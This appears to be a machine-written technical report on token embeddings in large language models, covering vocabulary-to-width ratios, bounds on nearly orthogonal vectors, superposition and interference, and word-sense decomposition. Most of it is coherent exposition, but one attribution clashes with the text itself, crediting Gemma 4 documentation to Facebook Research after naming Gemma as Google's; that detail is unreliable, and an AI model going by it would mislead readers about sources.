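# Token embeddings in large language models: representing tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions

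## What a token embedding is and why dimensions are scarce

A token embedding is a list of numbers that a language model stores for one unit of text. The units, called tokens, are mostly words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. All the lists in a model have the same length, so we can treat each one as a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. In this report, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the number of dimensions, or width. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still commonly study, has a V of 50,257 and a d of 768, or about 65 tokens per dimension. Newer models have larger vocabularies and mostly larger widths, but V is still many times larger than d.

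Learned word vectors are older than large language models. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed learning them inside a neural language model in the early 2000s, and in 2013 Tomas Mikolov's team at Google released word2vec, a toolkit built solely to produce them. In a large language model, the vectors are one component among others, and training adjusts them together with all the layers that use them, solely to improve next-token prediction.

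### From text to probabilities

GPT-2 small's tokenizer, a program separate from the model, splits the text "The cat sat on the" into five tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary: 464, 3797, 3332, 319, 262. The space before a word is part of the token, so "The" at the start and " the" at the end are different entries. Their numbers, 464 and 262, are only labels and don't indicate that the two are nearly the same word.

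The model uses each number to pick a row from the embedding table, a matrix with V rows and d columns. Row 3797 holds the 768 numbers for " cat". GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that encodes the position in the text, and the sum is the first hidden state at that position. Twelve layers then update the hidden states in turn. At each position, a layer uses the current state and the states at earlier positions to compute a change, then adds it to the current state. The hidden states have 768 dimensions in every layer.

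To predict the sixth token, the model takes the last hidden state at the fifth position, h, and multiplies it by a second V-by-d matrix, the output table W. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) writes this step as z = Wh. Each row of W gives one number, the logit of its token. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. The resulting V positive numbers sum to 1 and are the model's probabilities for the next token. A sampling rule picks one token, perhaps " mat", which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

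The input lookup copies one row per token, while the output step has to go through the whole table for every token it generates. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the output table has 262,208 rows of 2,560 numbers, and Kadav and colleagues put its size at 1.25 gibibytes in the usual 16-bit format.

### The lookup as a matrix product

Picking a token's row from the embedding table gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot vector by the table. The one-hot vector for token 3797 is a list of V numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in that token's position. Multiplying this vector by the table gives every row a weight of 0 except row 3797, which has a weight of 1, so the result is row 3797 unchanged. Software picks the row directly because the multiplication would waste time on zeros.

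One-hot vectors of different tokens are perpendicular because each token has its own dimension. The embedding table maps these V vectors into a space of d dimensions. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) starts from the textbook fact that such a space has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In GPT-2 small, the lookup therefore loses at least 49,489 of the 50,257 dimensions.

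A single dimension could give each of 50,257 tokens a different number, and a program that compared the numbers exactly could tell all the tokens apart. But a neural network reads vectors mostly by multiplying and adding. If the vectors have d dimensions, there are at most d of them, and none is a weighted sum of the others, then each token has a direction that gives a reading of 1 for that token and 0 for all the rest. With more than d vectors, not every token can have such a direction, so some directions that read 1 for their own token must also give nonzero readings for other tokens.

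### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2, and uses the same embedding table for input and output. Let the last hidden state be h = (0.6, 0.8).

| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 44% |
| cats | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 54% |
| dog | (−4, 3) | 0.0 | 0.4% |
| dogs | (−3, 4) | 1.4 | 1.5% |

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For "cat" and "cats" it is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, which is 5 for all four tokens here. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. For "cat" and "cats" it is 24 / 25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means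 opposite. The cosine similarity is 0 for "cat" and "dogs" and −0.28 for "cat" and "dog".

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. This table has four rows and rank 2. For example, the vector for "cats" equals 25/24 of the vector for "cat" plus 7/24 of the vector for "dog". A table of width d has rank at most d, so among any 769 rows of GPT-2 small's 768-wide table, at least one is an exact weighted sum of the rest.

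The last column shows the effect on a prediction. Although the hidden state points exactly along the vector for "cats", "cat" still receives 44% of the probability. With four perpendicular vectors of length 5 in four dimensions, a hidden state of the same length pointing along "cats" would give that token 98%. In the two-dimensional model, making the hidden state ten times as long also helps, raising "cats" to 88%. Turning the hidden state toward (−1, 1), the direction from "cat" to "cats", works badly because both dog tokens have far higher dot products with that direction than "cats" does.

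On the other hand, this arrangement has useful regularities that four perpendicular vectors would lack. The second coordinate is 3 for both singular nouns and 4 for both plurals, and the sign of the first coordinate separates cats from dogs.

Using one matrix for both input and output, as here, is called tying the embeddings, and GPT-2 does it. Tying can save a large share of a small model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Pythia, a family of research models with separate input and output tables. The two tables make up 73.4% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version and about 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Many developers therefore tie the embeddings in small models and keep them separate in large ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 family does this,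 with the change between 4 and 8 billion parameters. But every Gemma 4 model has tied embeddings, up to the one with 30.7 billion parameters, according to documentation from Facebook Research. Tying also forces one vector to serve two purposes, and Lopardo and colleagues find that the resulting compromise favours the output.

### Three things called embeddings

The rows of the embedding table are fixed once training ends. The row for " bank" is the same in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan, so Luisto calls such input embeddings context-free. After a few layers, however, the hidden state at " bank" also reflects the words before it, so the two sentences produce different vectors. Researchers can download the table and examine every row, but to study hidden states they have to choose texts to run through the model, and the results depend on that choice.

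Search engines and document databases use a third kind, the sentence embedding, which is one vector for a whole passage. A model computes it by processing all the passage's tokens and combining the resulting states. Developers usually train such models to give passages with similar meanings a high cosine similarity. Nobody trains the token table of an ordinary language model for that purpose, so there is no reason to expect its cosine similarities to behave like those between sentence embeddings.

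### How scarce the dimensions are

The table below lists two older models, followed by four open-weight models from 2026. One embedding table has V times d parameters.

| Model | V | d | V/d | Parameters in one table | Parameters in the model | Share of one table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 50,257 | 768 | 65.4 | 38.6 million | 124 million | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 128,256 | 4,096 | 31.3 | 525 million | 8 billion | 7% |
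| Qwen3.5 0.8B (2026) | 248,320 | 1,024 | 242.5 | 254 million | 0.8 billion | 32% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 248,320 | 4,096 | 60.6 | 1.02 billion | 9 billion | 11% |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 163,840 | 7,168 | 22.9 | 1.17 billion | 688 billion | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 129,280 | 7,168 | 18.0 | 927 million | 1.6 trillion | 0.06% |

GPT-2 small's exact total, 124,439,808, comes from *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which describes reproducing the model from random weights. The figures for the smaller Qwen3.5 model come from its model card, published by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, and those for the larger one come from Qwen's card for the 9B version. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the dimensions of the model from SK Telecom, a South Korean company. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the width of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model and rounds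 its vocabulary to 128K; the exact vocabulary size is in NVIDIA's configuration code for the series. A few rows in such tables are padding. The GPT-2 reproduction, for example, rounds the vocabulary up to 50,304 because graphics processors work faster with multiples of 128, and the extra rows never receive any probability.

Within a family, developers tend to keep the vocabulary and change the width, so the smallest models have the most tokens per dimension. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists nine models of Meta's OPT family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all with 50,272 tokens. The two Qwen3.5 models in the table also share a vocabulary, and the small one has four times as many tokens per dimension. Its embedding table also takes up about a third of its parameters. Park, Kim and colleagues write in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026)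 that the overhead of the embedding table becomes negligible above 100 billion parameters, and the last column supports this as far as storage goes.

Parameter counts have grown far more than widths. A.X K2 has more than five thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but is only about nine times as wide. *Kimi K3*, the model card of a 2026 system with 2.8 trillion parameters, gives the same width as A.X K2, 7,168. GPT-3 was wider in 2020, with 12,288 dimensions for 175 billion parameters, and because it used GPT-2's vocabulary, it had only four tokens per dimension. The very large models of 2026 are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Their developers can add parameters by adding sub-networks, without widening the hidden state.

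Dimensions are scarce because vocabularies are large. *MiniGPT* (2026) describes a teaching model that reads Shakespeare one character at a time, with a vocabulary of only 65 tokens and a width of 384. All its token vectors could be perpendicular, with hundreds of dimensions left over. But with characters as tokens, "The cat sat on the" is 18 tokens long instead of five, and the model has to run all its layers for each one.

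### Why nobody sets d equal to V

Every layer takes in and returns vectors of width d, so its number of parameters grows with the square of d. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that the feed-forward part of each GPT-2 layer expands the hidden state to four times its width, from 768 to 3,072. The feed-forward part then reduces it to 768 again, so it needs two matrices with 4d² parameters each. The attention part, which moves information between positions, has four matrices with d² parameters each. Apart from small terms, each layer has 12d² parameters, or about 7.1 million at a width of 768, and the twelve layers together have about 85 million.

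If d were 50,257, one layer would have 30 billion parameters and all twelve would have 364 billion, over 4,000 times as many as before and about twice as many as GPT-3. The computation for each token would grow by the same factor. Each token would have its own dimension, but the model would still have only twelve layers.

Giving each token its own dimension would also not be much use by itself. If the embedding table represented each token as a one-hot vector, the first layer would have to learn that " cat" and " cats" are related. It would do this by learning a matrix that assigns them similar vectors, which is an embedding table.

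### The two demands on each vector

Each token needs a vector that distinguishes it from all others. If " cat" and " cats" had the same row in the embedding table, no later layer could recover which one was in the text at that position. If they had the same row in the output table, the model would always give them equal probabilities. Distinguishing tokens therefore favors vectors that are far apart, and perpendicular vectors would work best.

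The vector also has to encode properties that the token shares with many others, such as being a noun, being plural, being French, starting with a capital letter, or belonging in computer code. When the vectors for " cat" and " lynx" share a component, whatever a layer has learned to do with that component applies to both tokens. This matters most for the rarer word, because it has few training examples. Shared components also help at the output, where a hidden state with a component for "a plural noun comes next" can raise the logits of thousands of plural nouns at once if their rows in the output table share that component. Vectors that share a component tend to have higher cosine similarity, so encoding shared properties pulls the vectors of related tokens together.

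The two demands matter to different degrees in the input and output tables. Lopardo and colleagues describe the input table as producing representations that the layers can compute with, and the output table as discriminating between tokens given the final hidden state. Both demands still apply to both tables. If the output vectors distinguished tokens perfectly but shared nothing, the model would have to learn the grammar of each noun separately, and it would confuse Tuesday with Thursday if the input vectors recorded only shared properties.

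Both demands must be met with the same d dimensions. The properties may well outnumber the dimensions too. If so, their directions have to overlap, as the tokens' vectors do, which is called superposition. The seriousness of this depends on how much overlap a model can tolerate. The limit of 768 directions in GPT-2 small applies to exactly perpendicular directions, and a reading that is off by a few per cent may do no harm.

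## How many nearly orthogonal vectors fit in a few thousand dimensions

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a short proof that d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular vectors. Suppose a weighted sum of perpendicular vectors of length 1 equals zero. The dot product of this sum with any one of the vectors must then also be zero. Perpendicular vectors have a dot product of 0, so every other term drops out and only that vector's own weight remains. Each weight is therefore 0, so no vector is a weighted sum of the others, and d dimensions have room for only d vectors with this property.

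The proof fails if the vectors overlap even slightly, because the other terms no longer drop out. In thousands of dimensions, fitting one vector beyond the limit requires only a tiny overlap. In two dimensions, three vectors can point 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine similarity (from here on, a cosine) of −0.5. The same arrangement in d dimensions, a regular simplex, has d + 1 vectors and a cosine of −1/d between any two. Strohmer and Heath show in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that no other arrangement of d + 1 vectors can make the largest overlap smaller. At a width of 4,096, any two of the 4,097 vectors are 90.014 degrees apart.

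We can fix a tolerance ε, require every pair of vectors to have a cosine between −ε and ε, and ask how many vectors fit. A tolerance of 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees.

### Random directions

If we draw two unit vectors at random in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely, we can rotate the space to place the first vector along the first coordinate axis without changing their cosine. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. This coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square has a mean of 1/d. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.036 at GPT-2 small's width of 768 and 1/64, or about 0.016, at a width of 4,096. Luisto describes 1/√d as the expected cosine, but it is the typical size of a cosine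 whose expected value is 0.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the probability density of x, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in d dimensions, as proportional to (1 − x²)^((d − 3)/2). In two dimensions, all angles are equally likely. From about five dimensions on, the angles closely follow a bell curve around 90 degrees, which narrows as d grows. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs are within 1.8 degrees of perpendicular.

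As the width grows, large cosines between random vectors become rare much faster than the typical cosine shrinks. At a width of 768, about one random pair in 180 has a cosine beyond ±0.1. At 4,096, the typical cosine is less than half as large, but the density gives only about one such pair in 7 billion.

### A count from Hoeffding's inequality

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 1.25 billion pairs, and a guarantee of near-orthogonality has to cover all of them. The easiest vectors to analyze are random sign vectors, in which each coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) uses such vectors to represent words, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) recommends them to people who construct transformer weights by hand and want to avoid one-hot vectors.

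The cosine between two random sign vectors is the average of d independent signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it is ε or more in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so adding the probabilities for all pairs shows that the chance of at least one cosine being that large is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). If N is at most e^(dε²/4), this chance is less than 1, so some choice of signs must keep every cosine below ε in size. With a tenth of that maximum number of vectors, a random draw succeeds at least 99% of the time.

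| Width d | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 6 | 75 | 2,165 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 12 | 317 | 28,000 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 28,000 | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 7,168 | 88 | 61 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10³¹ |

Where the table shows fewer than d vectors, the d coordinate axes are a better choice because they don't overlap at all. Beyond that point, the count grows exponentially with dε², where d is the width and ε is the tolerance, so doubling the tolerance has the same effect as quadrupling the width. At a width of 4,096, raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.15 multiplies the count by more than 300,000. The same sensitivity affects attempts to calculate a trained model's capacity from its embeddings. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) makes such a calculation with ε set at the mean cosine plus two standard deviations instead of at the largest cosine.

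*Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) finds the same growth rate for random points in a ball as for sign vectors, e^(dε²/4). But drawing all the vectors at once guarantees fewer of them than is possible. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that exponentially large nearly orthogonal sets exist. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) quotes a later result of theirs that guarantees at least e^(dε²/2) vectors. This exponent is twice Hoeffding's, which raises the guarantee at d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1 from 28,000 vectors to 784 million.

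Choosing the vectors one at a time shows where the improvement comes from. Each vector rules out only the directions that overlap with it by more than ε, and at this width and tolerance those are one 7-billionth of all directions. As long as there are fewer than 7 billion vectors, there is still room for another.

### The Welch bound

Lloyd Welch published a lower limit on the overlap between vectors in 1974. According to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009), he applied it to the design of signals that share a communication channel and should interfere with each other as little as possible. The best-known form of his bound concerns the largest cosine, but he derived it from an inequality about averages that is more useful for embeddings.

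Take N unit vectors v₁ to v_N. Multiplying each as a column by itself as a row gives a d-by-d matrix, and the average of these N matrices is the second-moment matrix M. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d are the vectors' mean squared components along d perpendicular axes. They can't be negative, and they add up to 1 because every vector has length 1. Squaring all the entries of M and adding them up gives the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Written out in terms of the vectors, the same total is the mean squared cosine over all N² ordered pairs, in which each vector also forms a pair with itself. Hence:

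mean of cos² = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d² ≥ 1/d

The inequality holds because d numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they all equal 1/d. Strohmer and Heath get the same result from the N-by-N matrix of dot products, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues apart from a factor of N.

The effective dimension is the inverse of the mean squared cosine. It equals d if the vectors are spread evenly over all d dimensions. If they are spread evenly over only 100, it is 100, however wide the model. A component that all the vectors share lowers it drastically. If the average cosine is 0.3, the mean squared cosine is at least 0.09, because the mean of the squares is at least the square of the mean. The effective dimension is then at most about 11, even at a width of 4,096.

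The four token vectors in the previous section's two-dimensional example have an effective dimension of exactly 2, the best possible value. Yet "cat" and "cats" have a cosine of 0.96, as do "dog" and "dogs". The average bound allows individual pairs to be almost parallel, because perpendicular or nearly perpendicular pairs offset them in the average.

The N pairs of a vector with itself all have a cosine of 1. Without them, the mean squared cosine is at least (N − d) / (d(N − 1)), and the largest squared cosine can't be smaller than the mean. So some pair of different vectors has a cosine of at least the square root of this expression in absolute value. This bound is 0 for N = d, since d vectors can all be perpendicular, and for N = d + 1 it is the simplex's 1/d. As N grows much larger, it approaches 1/√d from below.

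As the previous section explained, some unwanted readings are unavoidable even if each token has its own reading direction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives a lower bound on their typical size. This version of the bound assumes only that each direction reads 1 for its own vector and that the N-by-N table of readings has rank at most d, which is true for any set of reading directions in d dimensions. For the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 small, the unwanted readings have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.036, whatever the vectors and directions are.

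### Fifty thousand vectors at a width of 4,096

For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound puts the smallest possible root-mean-square cosine at about 0.015. Random vectors have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0156, only 4% higher. Training, or any other way of arranging the vectors, can therefore hardly reduce the typical overlap below that of random directions.

Cai and colleagues derive the distribution of the smallest angle among many random vectors. Based on that distribution, the largest cosine in this case is about 0.097 in absolute value, more than six times the Welch bound. A random draw has about an 84% chance of keeping the cosines of all 1.25 billion pairs within 0.1 of zero, although Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a set of only 28,000 vectors at that tolerance. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the largest cosine among 50,257 random vectors would be about 0.22.

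Vectors can attain the Welch bound exactly only for some values of N and d. The cosines of all pairs must then have the same absolute value, which Strohmer and Heath note is impossible for more than d(d + 1)/2 real vectors. Some smaller sets can't attain the bound either. For five vectors in three dimensions, the bound is 0.408, but the best arrangement has a largest cosine of 0.447.

For some widths, however, mathematicians have found arrangements that come very close. In four dimensions, one such arrangement contains the four coordinate axes and two sets of four perpendicular vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/2. One set has an even number of minus signs and the other an odd number. Any two of these twelve directions (counting opposite vectors as one direction) are either perpendicular or have a cosine of ±1/2. Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda (2008), in *Association schemes related to universally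 optimal configurations*, study the general version, which uses error-correcting codes called Kerdock codes. If the number of dimensions d is a power of 4, these codes yield d/2 + 1 sets of d perpendicular vectors, and vectors from different sets have a cosine of ±1/√d.

Since 4,096 is a power of 4, this gives 2,049 sets with 8,392,704 directions in total, and no cosine exceeds 1/64, or about 0.0156. For 50,000 vectors, the largest cosine is about 0.097 if they are random, and the theoretical minimum is 0.0150. GPT-2 small's width of 768 is three times 256, which is also a power of 4, so its coordinates can be split into three blocks of 256. Each block holds 33,024 directions with cosines of at most 1/16, and vectors in different blocks are perpendicular. The 768 dimensions therefore hold 99,072 directions with no cosine above 1/16, nearly twice the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

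For much larger sets, we know less precisely how small the largest cosine can be. The basic Welch bound never exceeds 1/√d, but it is the first of a family of bounds that *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) gives in full. Later bounds in the family use higher powers of the cosines and are stronger when N is huge. For 10 billion vectors at a width of 4,096, the second bound shows that the largest cosine must be at least 0.019, while Kainen and Kůrková's result guarantees that about 0.106 is achievable.

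### Luisto's simulations

Luisto used three methods to search by computer for good arrangements at widths from 32 to 2,048. The first drew random unit vectors, and the second projected perpendicular vectors from a larger space onto a random subspace. Both worked better when Luisto generated twice as many vectors as needed and discarded half to reduce the largest cosine. The third treated the vectors and their opposites as particles that repel each other and moved them step by step to lower the total energy.

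The table below shows the best results at a width of 768. The column for random vectors uses the formula from Cai and colleagues.

| Vectors in 768 dimensions | Largest cosine, random | Largest cosine, Luisto's best | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 3,000 | 0.19 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.034 |

8,000 vectors, more than ten times the number of dimensions, fit with all cosines below 0.1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only six. The Kerdock construction shows that the simulations of larger sets are not close to a mathematical limit, although Luisto suggests that similar results from different methods could be weak evidence of one. In 256 dimensions, the best simulation of 8,000 vectors has a largest cosine of 0.160, while the construction fits four times as many directions with a largest cosine of 0.0625. Gradual improvement from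 a random start evidently doesn't find such regular arrangements. There is little reason to expect gradient descent on text to find them either, since next-token prediction doesn't directly reward a small largest cosine.

Luisto also tried to calculate an upper limit from areas. Each vector is at the center of a cap on the unit sphere. If the vectors are far enough apart, the caps don't overlap, so their total area can't exceed that of the sphere. For a tolerance of 0.1 in 768 dimensions, this gives a limit of about 10¹³⁴ vectors. But for exactly perpendicular vectors, the same calculation gives a limit of 10¹¹⁶, when the true maximum is 768. In high dimensions, the caps leave almost all of the sphere uncovered, so area is a poor way to estimate how many vectors fit.

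### Why the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees so little

Writers on language models often justify the large number of nearly orthogonal directions with a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. The lemma applies to any k points in a space with any number of dimensions, and to any error δ between 0 and 1. If d is greater than 8 ln(k)/δ², there is a linear map into d dimensions that changes the squared distance between any two of the points by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. (The constant 8 is different in other versions.) The required d grows with the logarithm of k and doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions.

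For tokens, we apply the lemma to N one-hot vectors and the origin, which makes N + 1 points. Including the origin means that the map nearly preserves the vectors' lengths as well as the distances between them. In the worst case, two squared lengths shrink from 1 to 1 − δ while the squared distance between the vectors grows from 2 to 2(1 + δ). Their dot product is then −2δ, and dividing by the lengths gives a cosine of −2δ/(1 − δ). To keep every cosine within ε, we need δ = ε/(2 + ε), or 1/21 for a tolerance of 0.1. At a width of 4,096, N + 1 must then be less than e^1.16, or about 3.2, so the lemma guarantees only two nearly orthogonal vectors, even though the space has 4,096 mutually perpendicular ones.

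Luisto reaches the same relation between δ and ε, but the survey's general formula for N applies it backwards. In the case just described, the formula gives almost 100 billion vectors instead of two. Two of the survey's other figures also need correcting. At a tolerance of 0.1, the width at which the lemma first guarantees more than d vectors is about 37,100, not 29,748. At a width of 40,000, the lemma guarantees about 84,000 vectors, whereas the survey gives more than a million.

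The lemma gives a weak bound here because it must hold for every possible set of points, which is more than this problem requires, and because converting distances to cosines loses some precision. For small tolerances, the exponent is about dε²/32, an eighth of the one from Hoeffding's inequality. *The Transformer Cookbook* points out that giving each token a random sign vector is itself a Johnson-Lindenstrauss map of the one-hot vectors. Analyzing this map directly gives the much larger counts in the table above.

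### Telling tokens apart and keeping them apart

Tokens can be told apart in one dimension by exact comparison, and in two dimensions by dot products. If 50,000 unit vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with the others, so a program with unlimited precision could identify any token by its highest dot product.

But neighboring vectors on this circle are 0.0072 degrees apart, and their cosine is only 8 billionths less than 1, so ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. If the vectors were placed at random, the closest pair would typically be much closer, a few billionths of a radian apart by Cai and colleagues' formula for the circle.

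Nearly perpendicular vectors tolerate much larger errors than vectors spaced around a circle. Suppose something adds an error to a token's vector, and a program then looks for the nearest vector in the table. It finds the right token as long as the error is shorter than half the distance between the token's original vector and its nearest neighbor. This limit is 0.00006 on the circle and at least 0.67 for unit vectors with cosines of at most 0.1, which is over 10,000 times as large. Strohmer and Heath describe the same idea in coding theory, where engineers place code words as far apart on a sphere as possible to reduce the risk of decoding errors.

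Hidden states are sums of many vectors, which is another problem for the circle. Each of the 25,000 pairs of opposite vectors adds up to zero, so the pair can't be identified from its sum. If all cosines between different vectors are within 0.1 of zero, however, the sum of any five unit vectors in the set has a dot product of at least 0.6 with each of the five and at most 0.5 with any other vector in the set. With six vectors, these two ranges can overlap, but typical cosines are much closer to zero than the most extreme one, so the vectors in longer sums can usually still be identified.

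## Many properties in one vector: superposition and interference

Researchers use the word superposition for two different claims about embeddings. The first is that token vectors have to overlap whenever V exceeds d. The second is that each token's vector is a sum of property directions, such as one for plural and one for French, and that a model may have more of these directions than dimensions. The second claim is a hypothesis about trained models, and overlap between token vectors doesn't prove it. For example, sixteen perpendicular directions, each either added or left out, produce 65,536 different sums, which is enough to give every token in GPT-2 small its own vector using only 16 of the 768 dimensions. Those token vectors would overlap heavily even though the property directions wouldn't overlap at all.

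*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) uses "superposition" in a third, unrelated sense. Its method averages the embeddings of several consecutive tokens into one input during the first phase of training, then returns to ordinary training. This is meant to get through more text with the same amount of computation, and has no bearing on how much fits into one vector.

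### The error in reading one property

Suppose a vector v is the sum of k property directions, all of length 1. A layer can detect one property by taking the dot product of v with that property's direction p. Ideally, the result is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. The other directions in v add interference, which is the sum of their cosines with p. This sum has k − 1 terms if the property is present and k terms if it is absent.

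For random directions, each cosine has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1/d. The cosines are independent of each other, so the product of any two different ones averages 0. Squaring the sum of k cosines therefore leaves only the k squares, with a total mean of k/d, and the typical error is

√(k/d)

With 50 active properties at a width of 4,096, this is only 0.11, because most of the positive and negative cosines cancel.

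The formula doesn't include the total number of properties in the model, but that number matters because each absent property is another chance for a false alarm. The table below assumes 50,000 property directions and a layer that treats a property as present when its reading is above 0.5.

| Active properties | Typical error, d = 768 | False alarms per vector | Typical error, d = 4,096 | False alarms per vector |
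|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 1,250 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 8,200 | 0.22 | 590 |

To keep the average below one false alarm per vector, k must stay below about d / (8 ln N), where N is the number of property directions. At a width of 4,096, this allows 47 active properties if N is 50,000 and 37 if N is a million. A model can therefore have far more properties than dimensions if only a few of them are active in any one vector. This condition, called sparsity, is plausible for tokens because most of them aren't French, plural or part of a chemical name.

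Real properties differ in strength, so the sum of their squared strengths takes the place of k. One property with a strength of 10 therefore causes as much error as a hundred with a strength of 1. Once training has fixed the directions, the same combination of properties always produces the same errors.

### Word senses as a weighted sum

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied sums of this kind before large language models existed. They used 300-dimensional vectors from word2vec and similar methods, which give a word like "tie" a single vector for all its meanings. They claim that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of separate vectors for each sense, such as clothing or a drawn match. These are the vectors that would result if someone labeled every "tie" in the training text by sense and trained a vector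 for each. Each sense is weighted by its share of the word's occurrences.

Arora and colleagues base their explanation on a simple model of text, in which a topic vector c drifts slowly through the space and the probability of each word w is proportional to e raised to the power of c · v_w, where v_w is the word's vector. They derive that a word's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it, with the same transformation for all words. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing, then 70% of the passages averaged for "tie" are about clothing too. A linear transformation of a weighted average is the weighted average of the transformed parts, so the vector for "tie" is approximately an average of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test the linear relationship, they fitted the transformation on two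 thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The predicted vectors had an average cosine of about 0.95 with the real ones.

To test the main claim, they created ambiguous words with known senses. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it while keeping the vectors of the unaffected words fixed. With ten pairs, the new vectors had an average cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted weighted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still at least 0.75. But even with ten pairs, the squared error was about 30% of the predicted vector's squared length, so the fit is looser than these cosines suggest.

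Real ambiguous words were harder to test. Arora and colleagues computed a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. They then measured how close each word's vector was to the subspace spanned by its senses, and found average cosines of 0.72 to 0.76. A random vector would have a cosine of about 0.1 with a subspace spanned by three senses. But at a cosine of 0.73, the senses account for only about half of the vector's squared length.

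Finally, they recovered senses from the vectors alone. They searched for a set of about 2,000 directions, which they call atoms, such that every word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of at most five. The atoms for "tie" were close to these groups of words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, league
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, electrical
- operatic, soprano, baritone

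The last group is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say such mistakes are common for the fourth or fifth atom. About 100 atoms had no recognizable meaning. In a test with 200 ambiguous words, their program had to find each word's true senses in a list of 20. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as many as graduate students who weren't native speakers of English.

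With 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions, this is superposition in the second sense. Five equally strong atoms would cause a typical reading error of 0.13 by the formula above if their directions were random. The number of atoms was partly a choice, since a program can search for any number of directions. But searches from different random starting points found largely the same atoms, which would be unlikely if they were artifacts of the method.

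### A toy model with known properties

Nobody has a complete list of the properties in a trained language model, so nobody can check whether they all fit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem with a small network whose properties, which they call features, they made up themselves. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d dimensions, with d smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

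h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The vector h is therefore a weighted sum of these directions, and multiplying it by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each one. The bias b adds a constant to each dot product, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with 0. Training minimizes the squared differences between x and x′, each multiplied by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

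Without the ReLU, the loss, or total error, behaves approximately like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

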